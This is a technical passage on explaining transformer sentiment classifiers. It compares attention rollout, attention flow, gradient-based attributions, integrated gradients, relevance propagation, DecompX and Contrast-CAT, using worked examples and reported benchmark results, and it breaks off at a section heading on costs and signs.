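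*SignAttention* (2024) gives tentative evidence that small networks are easier to interpret. In a sign-language translation model, attention followed the signs in a video when the internal vectors had 16 dimensions but not when they had 32, though accuracy was nearly the same. However, the researchers judged the patterns by eye and varied the width of the whole network, not just the heads.

A direct test would need at least three sentiment classifiers with the same width and number of layers. The first could have 12 heads of 64 dimensions and the second 3 heads of 256, like the two six-layer versions of BERT that Devlin and colleagues trained. A third, with 3 heads of 64, would separate the effect of head size from that of the number of heads. Researchers could then compare how faithful the classifiers' explanations are on the same reviews.

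## What changes when layers are stacked

The exact sum for a one-layer classifier works because each value vector depends on a single word. From the second layer on, the vector at the position of "terrible" also contains information that earlier layers moved there from other words, so attention to that position is no longer attention to "terrible" alone.

### Tracing attention back to the words

Suppose a two-layer classifier has one head per layer and no residual connections. In the second layer, [CLS] gives 0.9 of its attention to the position of "terrible" and 0.1 to that of "not". An attention map of this layer makes "terrible" look nine times as important as "not". But in the first layer, the position of "terrible" gave 0.6 of its attention to "not" and 0.4 to itself, while the position of "not" attended only to itself. Tracing the attention back to the words gives 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 ×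 1 = 0.64 for "not" and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for "terrible".

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, turned this calculation into a method called attention rollout. For each layer, they average the attention matrices of all heads to get one matrix $W$. To allow for the residual connection, which adds a position's old vector to its new one, they average $W$ with the identity matrix $I$. They then multiply the layers together:

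$$R=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1,\qquad A_l=\tfrac12 W_l+\tfrac12 I$$

The row of $R$ for [CLS] gives each word's score. The matrix multiplication computes this score by multiplying the weights along each path from [CLS] down to the word and adding up the results.

Their second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and a word's score is the largest amount that can flow between it and [CLS]. The table shows the results of both methods for the example, assuming that [CLS] attended only to itself in the first layer.

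| Method | [CLS] | not | terrible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the second layer | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Traced back, no residual connections | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Rollout | 0.50 | 0.185 | 0.315 |
| Flow | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The flow scores add up to more than 1 because the method finds the maximum separately for each word. More importantly, accounting for residual connections ranks "terrible" first again. The order depends on how much of each new vector we assume comes from the old one. Rollout ranks "not" first if that share is below about 26% and "terrible" first if it is higher. Rollout always uses 50%, but in a real network the share depends on the lengths of the two vectors the layer adds.

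Flow is also slow to compute. Abnar and Zuidema give its running time as proportional to $d^2n^4$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, compared with $dn^2$ for rollout. By these estimates, going from a 19-word sentence to a 132-word review multiplies flow's running time by about 2,300 and rollout's by 48. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments because of its running time. Both methods also need a correction for models like GPT-2, whose left-to-right attention favours early words.

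### What rollout leaves out

Abnar and Zuidema tested their rollout and flow methods on a six-layer network that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the network needs to rely on "key". To rank the words by importance, they replaced them one at a time with an unknown-word token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation with this ranking was 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, but only 0.29 for the last layer's attention weights at [CLS]. The first layer's plain attention weights did almost as well as rollout and flow, at 0.69, probably because every position still holds its own word in that layer.

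The results on sentiment were much worse. For DistilBERT on 100 SST-2 sentences, the correlation with a gradient-based ranking was 0.09 for the last layer's attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout and flow improved on attention, but a correlation of 0.14 is close to no agreement.

One likely reason is that rollout uses only attention weights and ignores the value vectors, output matrices, layer normalization and feed-forward networks. In "The plot was terrible", where "The" gets half of the attention and contributes nothing, rollout would still rank "The" first among the words. Rollout's scores are also never negative, and they are the same whichever label is being explained. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, left rollout out of their comparison partly because it is typically not tied to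 a particular class and had done worse than methods that decompose the model's score.

Some of the attention that rollout multiplies may have no effect. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove that when a text has at least two more tokens than a head has dimensions, infinitely many sets of attention weights give the same output. With 132 tokens and 64 dimensions, the weights can vary in at least 67 independent directions without changing the output. Brunner and colleagues subtracted the part of the attention that has no effect in pre-trained BERT, which removed the large peak on the [SEP] token in the middle layers. The problem exists even in a one-layer model, but rollout carries it through every layer.

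Depth also makes the rows of the rollout matrix more alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) measure this in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* using the Dobrushin coefficient, half the largest total difference between any two rows. When it is close to zero, every position has nearly the same scores, so the [CLS] row contains almost nothing specific to [CLS]. If every layer spread its attention evenly over the text, the coefficient would halve with each layer, from 0.5 after one to 0.016 after six and 0.0002 after twelve.

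Attention in real networks is uneven, but Abnar and Zuidema found it close to uniform above the third layer of theirs. Biccari and colleagues found that the rows grew more alike with depth in trained transformers that predict age from blood chemistry and similar measurements. They did not test transformers on text. The shared row can still give some inputs more weight than others, but Biccari and colleagues caution that a shared row alone is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

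### How long a position keeps its word

Rollout rows can be similar without the vectors becoming alike. According to work by Dong and others, summarised in the handout *It’s not that deep! (or is it?)* (2024), a network made only of attention layers would quickly lose the differences between positions as it got deeper. Residual connections can prevent this, and feed-forward networks can slow it down.

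Brunner and colleagues tested how well each input token can be identified from its vector at each layer of pre-trained BERT. Using 408 texts averaging 58 tokens, they trained a linear map for each layer to turn a position's vector back into its original embedding. They then checked which token in the same text had the embedding closest to the result. Even at the last layer, it was the correct token 93% of the time.

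A word can be recognisable from a vector without making up most of it. Brunner and colleagues therefore also used gradients to measure how sensitive each vector is to each input word, and converted the results into shares that add up to 100%.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own word | Positions where another word has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
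| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

An equal split among 58 tokens would give each about 1.7%, so the position's own word still stands out after twelve layers. But almost nine-tenths of the sensitivity is to other words, mostly nearby ones. A column marked "terrible" in an attention map of the last layer is therefore labeled with the correct position, but the label gives little information about what the vector there contains.

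These figures suggest that halving the depth of a twelve-layer classifier makes its attention maps only slightly easier to read. Most of the mixing happens early, and the median share is already down to 14.4% after six layers. The big difference is between one layer, where [CLS] reads unmixed words, and any larger number. (DistilBERT may mix words at a different rate from the first six layers of BERT, and fine-tuning on reviews could change the figures for both.)

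### Zero, one and two layers

One can also start with the smallest network and add layers, instead of following attention through a finished network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) did this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, using text generators without feed-forward networks and leaving layer normalization out of their equations. The network can then be written as a product with one factor per layer, and multiplying it out gives a sum with one term for each path through the network.

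With zero layers, the network predicts the next token directly from the current one. It can learn only which tokens tend to follow others, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer, each head adds rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, then C is more likely". A head stores which earlier tokens to attend to separately from what to predict, so it cannot adjust each combination of A, B and C independently. For example, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

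One can read all these rules from the weights, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each head's table of how attended tokens affect predictions has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of such a model to understanding a giant linear regression, because they understand the procedure but nobody can hold all of it in mind.

A sentiment classifier is much simpler because the current token is always [CLS] and the model predicts only one score, so the table shrinks to one value effect per word. With zero layers, no information from the review would reach [CLS], so every review would get the same label.

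With two layers, a second-layer head can use the output of a first-layer head in three ways. Suppose a first-layer head has copied information about "not" to the position of "terrible".

- In V-composition, a second-layer head passes this information on to [CLS] as part of the value it takes from "terrible".
- In K-composition, the information changes the key at "terrible", and so how much attention [CLS] gives to that position.
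- In Q-composition, whatever [CLS] itself gathered in the first layer changes its query, and so what it looks for in the second.

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined most closely, only K-composition was significant. It connected one first-layer head, which mostly attends to the previous token, to several second-layer heads, which Elhage and colleagues call induction heads. Together, these heads continue repeated sequences. If the text contains A followed by B, the first-layer head marks the position of B as coming after A. When A appears again, an induction head attends to the position with that mark and predicts B. Elhage and colleagues confirmed that induction heads work even on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language cannot help.

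The attention map of an induction head correctly shows that the head attended to B, but not that it did so because of information the first layer had written there. Rollout doesn't show this either. It multiplies attention matrices to trace how information moves, which covers V-composition, but it takes the attention weights as given and so misses how K- and Q-composition affect them. In this model, removing all the paths that run through two heads, with the attention weights held fixed, made little difference to the predictions. Rollout would therefore have missed the important mechanism and added paths that hardly mattered.

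### Counting the paths

If the attention weights are fixed and there are no feed-forward networks, a path has $H+1$ options at each layer with $H$ heads. It can pass through one of the heads or skip the layer along the residual connection. A network with $L$ layers therefore has

$$(H+1)^L$$

paths. The first four rows of the table are the models from Brown and colleagues' experiment, all with 48 heads in total.

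| Layers × heads per layer | Paths |
|---|---|
| 1 × 48 | 49 |
| 2 × 24 | 625 |
| 3 × 16 | 4,913 |
| 6 × 8 | 531,441 |
| 6 × 12 (DistilBERT) | 4.8 million |
| 12 × 12 (BERT-base) | 23 trillion |

Brown and colleagues claim that wide, shallow classifiers are easier to interpret, and the path counts support this better than the attention maps they offer as evidence. The one-layer and six-layer models have the same number of heads and similar accuracy, but the six-layer model has more than 10,000 times as many paths, even without counting Q- and K-composition. In the model with two layers of 24 heads, each second-layer head's attention scores depend on 25 possible paths to the query and 25 to the key, which gives 625 combinations per head.

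The number of paths is only an upper limit on what has to be explained. In the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, most heads did not build on others to any substantial degree. Apart from the heads that did, the network behaved like a larger one-layer model. But the expansion into paths cannot pass through feed-forward networks, and Elhage and colleagues call this a major weakness of their work.

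### What one layer cannot do efficiently

A shallow network would not be much use if it could not handle negation. If every "not" flips the label, negation works like parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs are "on". In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) determine exactly how many heads a single layer needs to compute parity without a feed-forward network.

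Take the phrases "very good", "not good", "very bad" and "not bad". With one head, the score is a fraction $N/D$. The denominator $D$ is the sum of the exponentials in the softmax, which is always positive, so the sign of $N$ decides the label. $N$ is a constant plus one term for the first word and one for the second. Both sides of the following equation therefore contain the same terms:

$$N(\text{very good})+N(\text{not bad})=N(\text{not good})+N(\text{very bad})$$

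If all four labels were correct, the left side would be positive and the right side negative, which is impossible. So the two-head classifier that handled "not good" and "not bad" earlier used the fewest heads possible.

The general proof works the same way. With $k$ heads, putting the fractions over a common denominator gives products of $k$ factors. Each factor depends on at most one word, so each product depends on at most $k$ words. Rajaraman and colleagues also construct a model that computes the parity of $k$ inputs with $k$ heads, and prove that larger heads or more precise numbers cannot replace a missing head. For almost all yes-or-no functions of $n$ inputs, the required number of heads grows at least as fast as $2^n/n^2$.

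This hardly limits a classifier with 48 heads in practice, because no review reverses its meaning 48 times. A feed-forward network also avoids the problem on short texts, because it can combine the words after attention has gathered them. Other limits remain no matter what follows attention. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a single layer can do what induction heads do only if the product of the number of heads, their dimension and the bits per number grows in proportion to the length of the text. Two layers can do it with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and the bits per number need to grow only with the logarithm of the length.

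In their proof, two people each hold part of the text. The first has a long list of yes-or-no values, and the second knows which value matters. Since a head only computes a weighted average, the first person can summarise their part with one average vector and one total weight per head. If the layer solved the task, the second person could work out the answer from these summaries. But the first person does not know which value matters, so the summaries must be large enough to encode all of them. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) reports a similar limit for checking whether brackets match.

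Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, use the same kind of argument for questions that combine two facts, such as when Chopin's father was born. Something similar happens in ordinary language when "it" refers to "this deficiency", which itself refers to an earlier sentence. One layer with $H$ heads of $d$ dimensions and $p$ bits per number cannot answer every such question about $n$ people if

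$$n\log_2 n > H(d+1)p$$

For 48 heads with 64 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the right side is 49,920, so the theorem applies only to texts that mention more than 4,000 people, far more than any film review does. As with parity, one layer is inefficient in principle but large enough for texts the length of a film review.

Further layers continue to add abilities. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) study strings made of alternating blocks, such as a's, then b's, then a's again. They prove that limited-precision transformers that read from left to right can recognise strings with exactly $k+2$ blocks, but not $k+3$, when they have $k$ layers. Trained networks came close to this prediction. One layer reached 100% accuracy for three blocks and 22% for four, while two layers reached 100% for four and 51% for five. According to Yang and colleagues, *Theoretical limitations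 of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a related result for chains of facts. A network one layer too shallow for the chain must be impractically wide, but with one more layer a modest width is enough.

By analogy, one layer could check that a review goes from praise to criticism and back to praise, but not that it then returns to criticism. Sentiment classification rarely requires counting such changes.

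A single layer has fewer paths, but the theory implies that without a feed-forward network it has to spread a negation over several heads, none of which computes it alone. A deeper network that negates "good" at the word's own position could therefore be easier to explain.

### How much depth trained models use

The path counts assume that every layer builds on all the layers below it. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) calls this compositional assembly and distinguishes it from incremental refinement, in which each layer makes a small correction to the same answer. If a deep classifier relies mostly on incremental refinement, its extra layers add less that needs explaining.

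Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found signs of refinement in large text generators. They skipped layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 while it processed maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers after it or on predictions for later tokens, but it affected the prediction at the current token about as much as skipping a lower layer did.

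If a twelve-layer classifier behaved like this, its paths could combine heads freely in the first six layers and then pass through at most one head in the last six. That would reduce BERT's 23 trillion paths to about 350 million, which is still about 70 times as many as in DistilBERT. One also could not ignore the upper layers, because a classifier makes its only prediction at the current token.

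Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the internal vectors of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model seems to spread the same computation across more layers, so each step is smaller but not necessarily different in kind.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to measure the proportion of a network's layers that are useful. In Qwen 2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers, this proportion stayed roughly the same as the models grew, and it did not rise on harder problems. But it depends heavily on how "useful" is defined. For one 28-layer model on an everyday language task, the proportion was 64% if the useful part ends where layers switch from erasing information to strengthening it, and 96% if it ends where the model's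 leading predictions begin to resemble the final ones.

By a third measure, another 28-layer model had an effective depth of 20 layers for everyday language, 1 for grade-school maths and 24 for competition maths. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are unstable, so their figures are poor evidence that any particular layer is idle.

Fine-tuning may change how models use their depth. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories and asked how two of the people were related, which required combining two to ten relationships. Among models without fine-tuning, only some of the larger ones reached plausible answers in earlier layers when the story was easier. The evidence that depth use varied with difficulty was clearer for GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on the task, especially when the training did not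 try to preserve their general language ability. These models used more layers to combine information from longer stories and reached an answer in earlier layers for easier ones.

Sentiment classifiers usually get this less restricted kind of fine-tuning, so they may use more of their depth than the results for general text generators suggest. Sajjad and colleagues fine-tuned their models after removing layers, so their RoBERTa results show that six layers are enough for the task, but not whether a twelve-layer classifier uses the other six. Testing this would require fine-tuning all twelve layers first and then skipping them one at a time, separately for plain praise and for reviews with negation.

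## Attributing a prediction with gradients and relevance rules

Gradient methods and relevance propagation start from the classifier's score and work back to the words, so they take into account what rollout leaves out, including the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and the label. Gradients measure how the score responds to small changes in a word's embedding. Relevance propagation divides the score itself among the parts of each layer in turn.

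### From a gradient to a score for each word

In BERT, the embedding $e_t$ of the token at position $t$ has 768 entries, and the gradient $\nabla_{e_t}f$ contains the slope of the score $f$ with respect to each of them. An attribution needs one number per word, and two common choices are

$$\text{gradient norm}=\lVert\nabla_{e_t}f\rVert,\qquad \text{gradient}\times\text{input}=e_t^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_t}f$$

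The norm of the gradient is either the sum of its entries' absolute values or its length as a vector. It is never negative, so it can show that the score is sensitive to a word but not whether the word raises or lowers the score. Gradient times input can be positive or negative, and it equals the change in the score between a zero embedding and the real one if the slope were constant. Lopardo and colleagues also consider the mean of the gradient's entries. Its sign shows whether the score would rise or fall if every entry of the embedding increased by the same amount, which does not correspond to any change in wording.

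For their one-layer classifier, they prove an exact formula for the gradient. With $w_t$ for the value effect of a word and $f_i$ for the output of head $i$, it is

$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_t^{(i)}\left[\bigl(W_\ell^{(i)}W_v^{(i)}\bigr)^{\top}+\frac{w_t^{(i)}-f_i}{\sqrt{d}}\,\bigl(W_k^{(i)}\bigr)^{\top}q^{(i)}\right]$$

Here $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the value and key matrices, $q$ is the query at [CLS] and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Changing the embedding affects the score in two ways. The term with $W_v$ covers the change in the word's value effect, and the attention weight determines how much of that change reaches the score. The term with $W_k$ covers the change in the attention weight itself. Extra attention moves the head's output towards the word's value effect, by more when the two are far apart and not at all when they are equal.

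Both terms contain the attention weight, which partly explains why gradient scores tend to correlate with attention in such a model. Lopardo and colleagues warn that this may not hold in deeper models.

In "The plot was terrible", the single head's output is −0.61. The derivative of the output with respect to a word's raw attention score (its logit) is $\alpha_t(w_t-f)$. For "The", which has an attention weight of 0.5 and no value effect, this is 0.5 × (0 + 0.61) = 0.305. The derivative is positive because more attention to "The" leaves less for "terrible", which moves the output up towards zero. "Plot" has a positive derivative for the same reason, although its value effect is slightly negative. The four derivatives add up to zero because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the softmax unchanged.

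In this classifier, gradient times input equals a word's contribution plus the product of its raw attention score and this derivative. The table is based on assumed raw scores of 1.61, 0, 0 and 1.10, which produce the attention weights in the example. The last column gives the results of a method explained below.

| Word | Contribution | Derivative for raw attention score | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
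|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | +0.305 | +0.491 | +0.202 |
| plot | −0.010 | +0.051 | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| was | 0 | +0.061 | 0 | 0 |
| terrible | −0.600 | −0.417 | −1.058 | −0.795 |
| Sum | −0.610 | 0 | −0.577 | −0.610 |

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

A gradient measures only how the prediction responds to small changes around the actual input. If a head already gives "terrible" nearly all of its attention, its output almost equals that word's value effect, so the attention term is close to zero even though the attention may be the reason for the label.

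Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a remedy in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Integrated gradients start from a baseline input $e'$, move in a straight line to the real input $e$ and average the gradients along the way. For entry $j$ of the embedding at position $t$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,j}=(e_{t,j}-e'_{t,j})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(e'+s(e-e')\bigr)}{\partial e_{t,j}}\,ds$$

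Adding up the entries gives one number per word. These numbers satisfy completeness:

$$\sum_t\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_{t,j}=f(e)-f(e')$$

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. It also provides a check on the arithmetic. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, and if the word scores add up to a total far from the one completeness requires, the sum needs more steps.

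The original paper suggests a zero embedding as the baseline for text. The table uses zero embeddings for the four words and leaves [CLS] unchanged. The baseline's score is zero, so the attributions add up to the review's full score of −0.61. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other options, including the average input, a sample from the training data and a paraphrase of the sentence. Each can give different attributions because it compares the review with a different input. If the baseline's score were −2, the attributions for this negative review would add up to +1.39.

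The original paper also says that most networks have a baseline with a prediction near zero, assuming outputs between 0 and 1. In a two-label sentiment classifier, a baseline with a positive probability near zero is a very negative text, so the attributions would compare the review with that text. A neutral baseline has a positive probability near 50%, which corresponds to a score near zero.

Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, so the sign of a small attribution can still be arbitrary. Suppose a different key matrix raised all four raw attention scores in the example by 1. The attention weights, contributions and prediction would not change, but gradient times input for "plot" would go from −0.010 to +0.041, and its integrated gradient from −0.017 to +0.019. "Terrible" would stay clearly negative under both methods.

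### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) was first a method for finding the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. It assigns the whole score to the output and then redistributes it, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Under its conservation rule, as Arras and colleagues explain, the relevance in every layer adds up to the score:

$$f=\sum_t R_t^{l}\qquad\text{for every layer } l \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } L$$

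Here $R_t^l$ is the relevance of position $t$ at layer $l$, and layer 0 is the input. In a linear layer, input $i$ adds $z_{ij}$ to output $j$, and the output's total, including any bias, is $z_j$. Each input then receives relevance in proportion to what it added:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents huge scores when inputs nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9, the output is 0.1, and without $\varepsilon$ a relevance of 1 would split into 30 and −29. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it splits into 15 and −14.5, but half of the relevance is lost. Biases also absorb some relevance, so the words' scores strictly add up to the prediction only if every bias is zero, as Arras and colleagues note.

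The usual rule for an activation function passes all the relevance through. Sarpong and Commey point out that LRP with this rule gives the same result as gradient times input in networks that have no biases and whose only nonlinear step is to set negative values to zero. Transformers need further rules because they also contain softmax, products of two computed quantities and layer normalization.

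*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalization as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. Its version of LRP treats the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalization as constants, so relevance passes only through the value vectors and not back to the queries and keys. For "The plot was terrible", this gives exactly the contributions in the table. Later papers sometimes call this version CP-LRP.

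*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also propagates relevance through the attention weights. When the network multiplies an attention weight by a value, each gets half of the product's relevance. The attention weights' relevance then passes back through the softmax by a rule equivalent to gradient times input for that step, and the queries and keys share what remains.

In the example, the values and the attention weights each receive −0.305. The softmax rule passes on +0.016 in place of the attention weights' −0.305, so the inputs receive −0.289 in total, less than half the score. Arras and colleagues justify such losses by comparing softmax to a layer with a bias, since softmax gives each word some attention even when all raw scores are zero. This may be a sensible way to treat softmax, but it means AttnLRP's scores need not add up to the prediction.

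Relevance can also be lost through the position vectors. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers violate conservation by ignoring the network's encoding of position. In Lopardo and colleagues' classifier, for example, part of each value effect comes from the word's position, so some of the relevance belongs to that position.

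### Which word gets the blame for "not good"

Holding attention constant matters most when attention determines the label. In the earlier two-head classifier, "not" makes "not good" negative only by drawing attention away from "good" in the head where "good" is positive. The table shows each method's attributions for this example, assuming that all raw attention scores are zero except that of "not" in that head.

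| Method | not | good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with attention held constant | 0 | −0.300 | −0.300 |
| AttnLRP | −0.099 | −0.150 | −0.348 |
| Gradient × input | −0.396 | −0.300 | −0.696 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | −0.335 | +0.035 | −0.300 |

(AttnLRP's sum includes −0.099 for the query at [CLS].)

Only integrated gradients give the answer most readers would expect. LRP with constant attention assigns all the relevance to "good", but the total is correct, so a completeness check would not reveal the problem. This small example does not prove that integrated gradients work better in a real network, where the path from a zero embedding passes through inputs absent from the classifier's training data.

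*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite order in BERT-base fine-tuned on sentiment datasets, ranking methods by how well their scores correlate with the effect of masking one token at a time.

| Method | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| LRP with attention held constant | 0.52 | 0.26 |

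The figures for integrated gradients may understate how well the method works. You and colleagues divided the scores for each text by their sum. This reverses every sign when the sum is negative, which could pull the average correlation towards zero. The advantage of constant attention is clear only on SST. When the researchers instead removed words in order of importance, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST and slightly worse on IMDb.

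According to You and colleagues, much of AttnLRP's error comes from the softmax rule, which uses a straight-line approximation. If several raw attention scores are large but similar, the attention looks flat, and the slope is a poor guide to what would happen if one of the words were removed. Treating attention as constant instead helped most in the middle and later layers of BERT, with a steep improvement from about layer 6. The approximation might therefore cause less error in a shallow classifier. But the last layers of a network trained with six layers may do what BERT does in layers 10 to 12, and You and colleagues did not test such a network.

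Their paper also shows that the scores from equal splitting depend on the order of multiplication. For example, in 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, if the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the relevance scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any of the three numbers to zero removes the whole 24. When two small image classifiers computed the same function in different orders, the correlation between their AttnLRP scores was only 0.79. Integrated gradients avoid this problem because they depend only on the function.

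### Carrying each word forward through the layers

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, work from the words towards the score. They split the vector at every position into one part per input token,

$$x_i^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}x_{i\leftarrow k}^{\ell}$$

where $x_{i\leftarrow k}^{\ell}$ is the part of position $i$'s vector at layer $\ell$ that comes from token $k$. DecompX sends all the parts through each layer separately. At the end, it passes the parts at [CLS] through the final classification layers, which gives each token a positive or negative score for each label. The scores for a label add up to the model's score for it.

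Rollout reduces each part to a single weight before moving to the next layer, so it cannot tell whether two parts point in the same direction or cancel out. DecompX keeps the full vectors and avoids this loss. Its approximations come at other points in each layer:

- It uses the attention weights the model actually computed and gives no token credit for changing them, so for "not good" its scores would match those of LRP with constant attention.
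- It treats the divisor in layer normalization as fixed.
- It replaces the activation function with a straight line through zero that gives the correct output for this input but not necessarily for others.
- It divides each bias among the tokens, with more going to parts that are long and closely aligned with the bias.

The "dull" and "slow" example shows how much the treatment of biases can affect attributions. A feed-forward unit lowers the score by 0.3, but only when both words are present. Together the words supply 0.8, and a bias of −0.5 keeps the unit inactive when either is missing. LRP gives each word −0.4 and the bias +0.5. DecompX divides the bias equally between the words, which leaves each with −0.15. Removing either word changes the score by the full 0.3. All three results are correct, but they measure different quantities.

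Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT-base by masking the words it ranked highest and measuring how much the label's probability dropped, a measure called comprehensiveness. On SST-2, the average drop was 0.627, compared with 0.416 for the best earlier method based on splitting vectors, 0.340 for integrated gradients and 0.310 for gradient times input. When they kept only the top 10% of tokens, roughly two words in a typical sentence, accuracy fell by 2.64 points.

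The comparison with gradients is not quite fair, because Modarressi and colleagues reduced the gradient vectors to their lengths, which have no sign. A method without signs gives high ranks both to words that strongly support the label and to words that strongly oppose it, and masking the opposing words raises the label's probability. DecompX also did much worse when they left out the classification layers and used vector lengths as scores. That change reduced its performance more than leaving out the feed-forward networks did, while leaving out the biases had little effect. Much of DecompX's lead may therefore come from its signed scores, which show which label each word supports.

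### Contrast-CAT

Han, Lee and Lee (2025) use other reviews as baselines in *Contrast-CAT*. Their method builds on AttCAT, which multiplies a token's internal vector at each layer by the gradient and by the average attention to that token. They argue that these vectors also contain features unrelated to the label. In "It is very slow", AttCAT failed to identify "slow" as important for the negative label.

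Contrast-CAT subtracts the internal vectors of a reference text for which the classifier gives the label a probability below 0.001. For the negative label, the references include "Exhilarating, funny and fun". The score of token $i$ is

$$I_R(x)_i=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\hat\alpha_i^{\ell}\;\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial A_i^{\ell}}\cdot\bigl(A_i^{\ell}-R_i^{\ell}\bigr)$$

where $A_i^{\ell}$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$, $R_i^{\ell}$ is the reference's vector at that position, $\hat\alpha_i^{\ell}$ is the average attention and $f_c$ is the score for the label. At each layer, this resembles integrated gradients with a single step and a real opposing review as the baseline, but the scores do not satisfy completeness. The subtraction also compares positions, not meanings, so whatever word happens to be fourth in the reference becomes the baseline for "slow".

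To depend less on any single reference, Han and colleagues use 30 per label, which gives 30 sets of scores for each review. They test each set by deleting its highest-ranked tokens one by one and recording how far the label's probability falls. They then average only the sets whose average drop is at least one standard deviation above the mean.

The method was tested on BERT-base, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with reviews from Amazon, Yelp, SST-2 and IMDb and news articles from AG News. The table shows comprehensiveness on SST-2 for BERT-base and how the methods ranked on two of the models. Comprehensiveness also depends on how a model reacts to missing words, so only the order of methods is comparable across models. CAT is AttCAT without the attention weights. TIS masks groups of tokens and measures how the output changes.

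| Method | BERT-base | Rank on BERT-base | Rank on DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-CAT | 0.654 | 1 | 1 |
| TIS | 0.463 | 2 | 4 |
| AttCAT | 0.461 | 3 | 2 |
| CAT | 0.452 | 4 | 3 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.386 | 5 | 5 |
| Rollout | 0.329 | 6 | 6 |

The methods ranked similarly on both models, except that TIS had a negligible lead over AttCAT on BERT-base. Rollout came last on both, even though it uses every layer and raw attention uses only one.

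Much of Contrast-CAT's lead comes from its filter, which selects scores using nearly the same deletion test as the benchmark. Averaged over the four review datasets, Contrast-CAT scored 0.696 on BERT-base with the filter and 0.556 without it, while TIS scored 0.534. Subtracting references and weighting by attention thus give only a small advantage over TIS, which might also improve with a filter. The sufficiency result is somewhat more independent of the filter, because that test removes the lowest-ranked words first. Contrast-CAT also led on sufficiency, scoring 0.147 on SST-2 compared with 0.205 for AttCAT (lower is better).

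Han and colleagues did not compare Contrast-CAT with integrated gradients, AttnLRP or DecompX. They included two older forms of LRP, which scored 0.310 and 0.400 on SST-2. The version that scored 0.400 comes from Voita and colleagues, who stopped propagating relevance before it reached the words because they wanted to rank attention heads. These results are therefore weak evidence about newer versions of LRP.

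Another of their tests checks whether an explanation depends on the label. They computed scores for the predicted label and for another label, then compared how the two sets of scores ranked the words. Raw attention and rollout gave identical rankings. For Contrast-CAT and AttCAT, the rank correlation was below 0.05 on all four review datasets. A method that gives the same ranking for both labels cannot show which words favour a positive label and which favour a negative one.

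### Costs and signs

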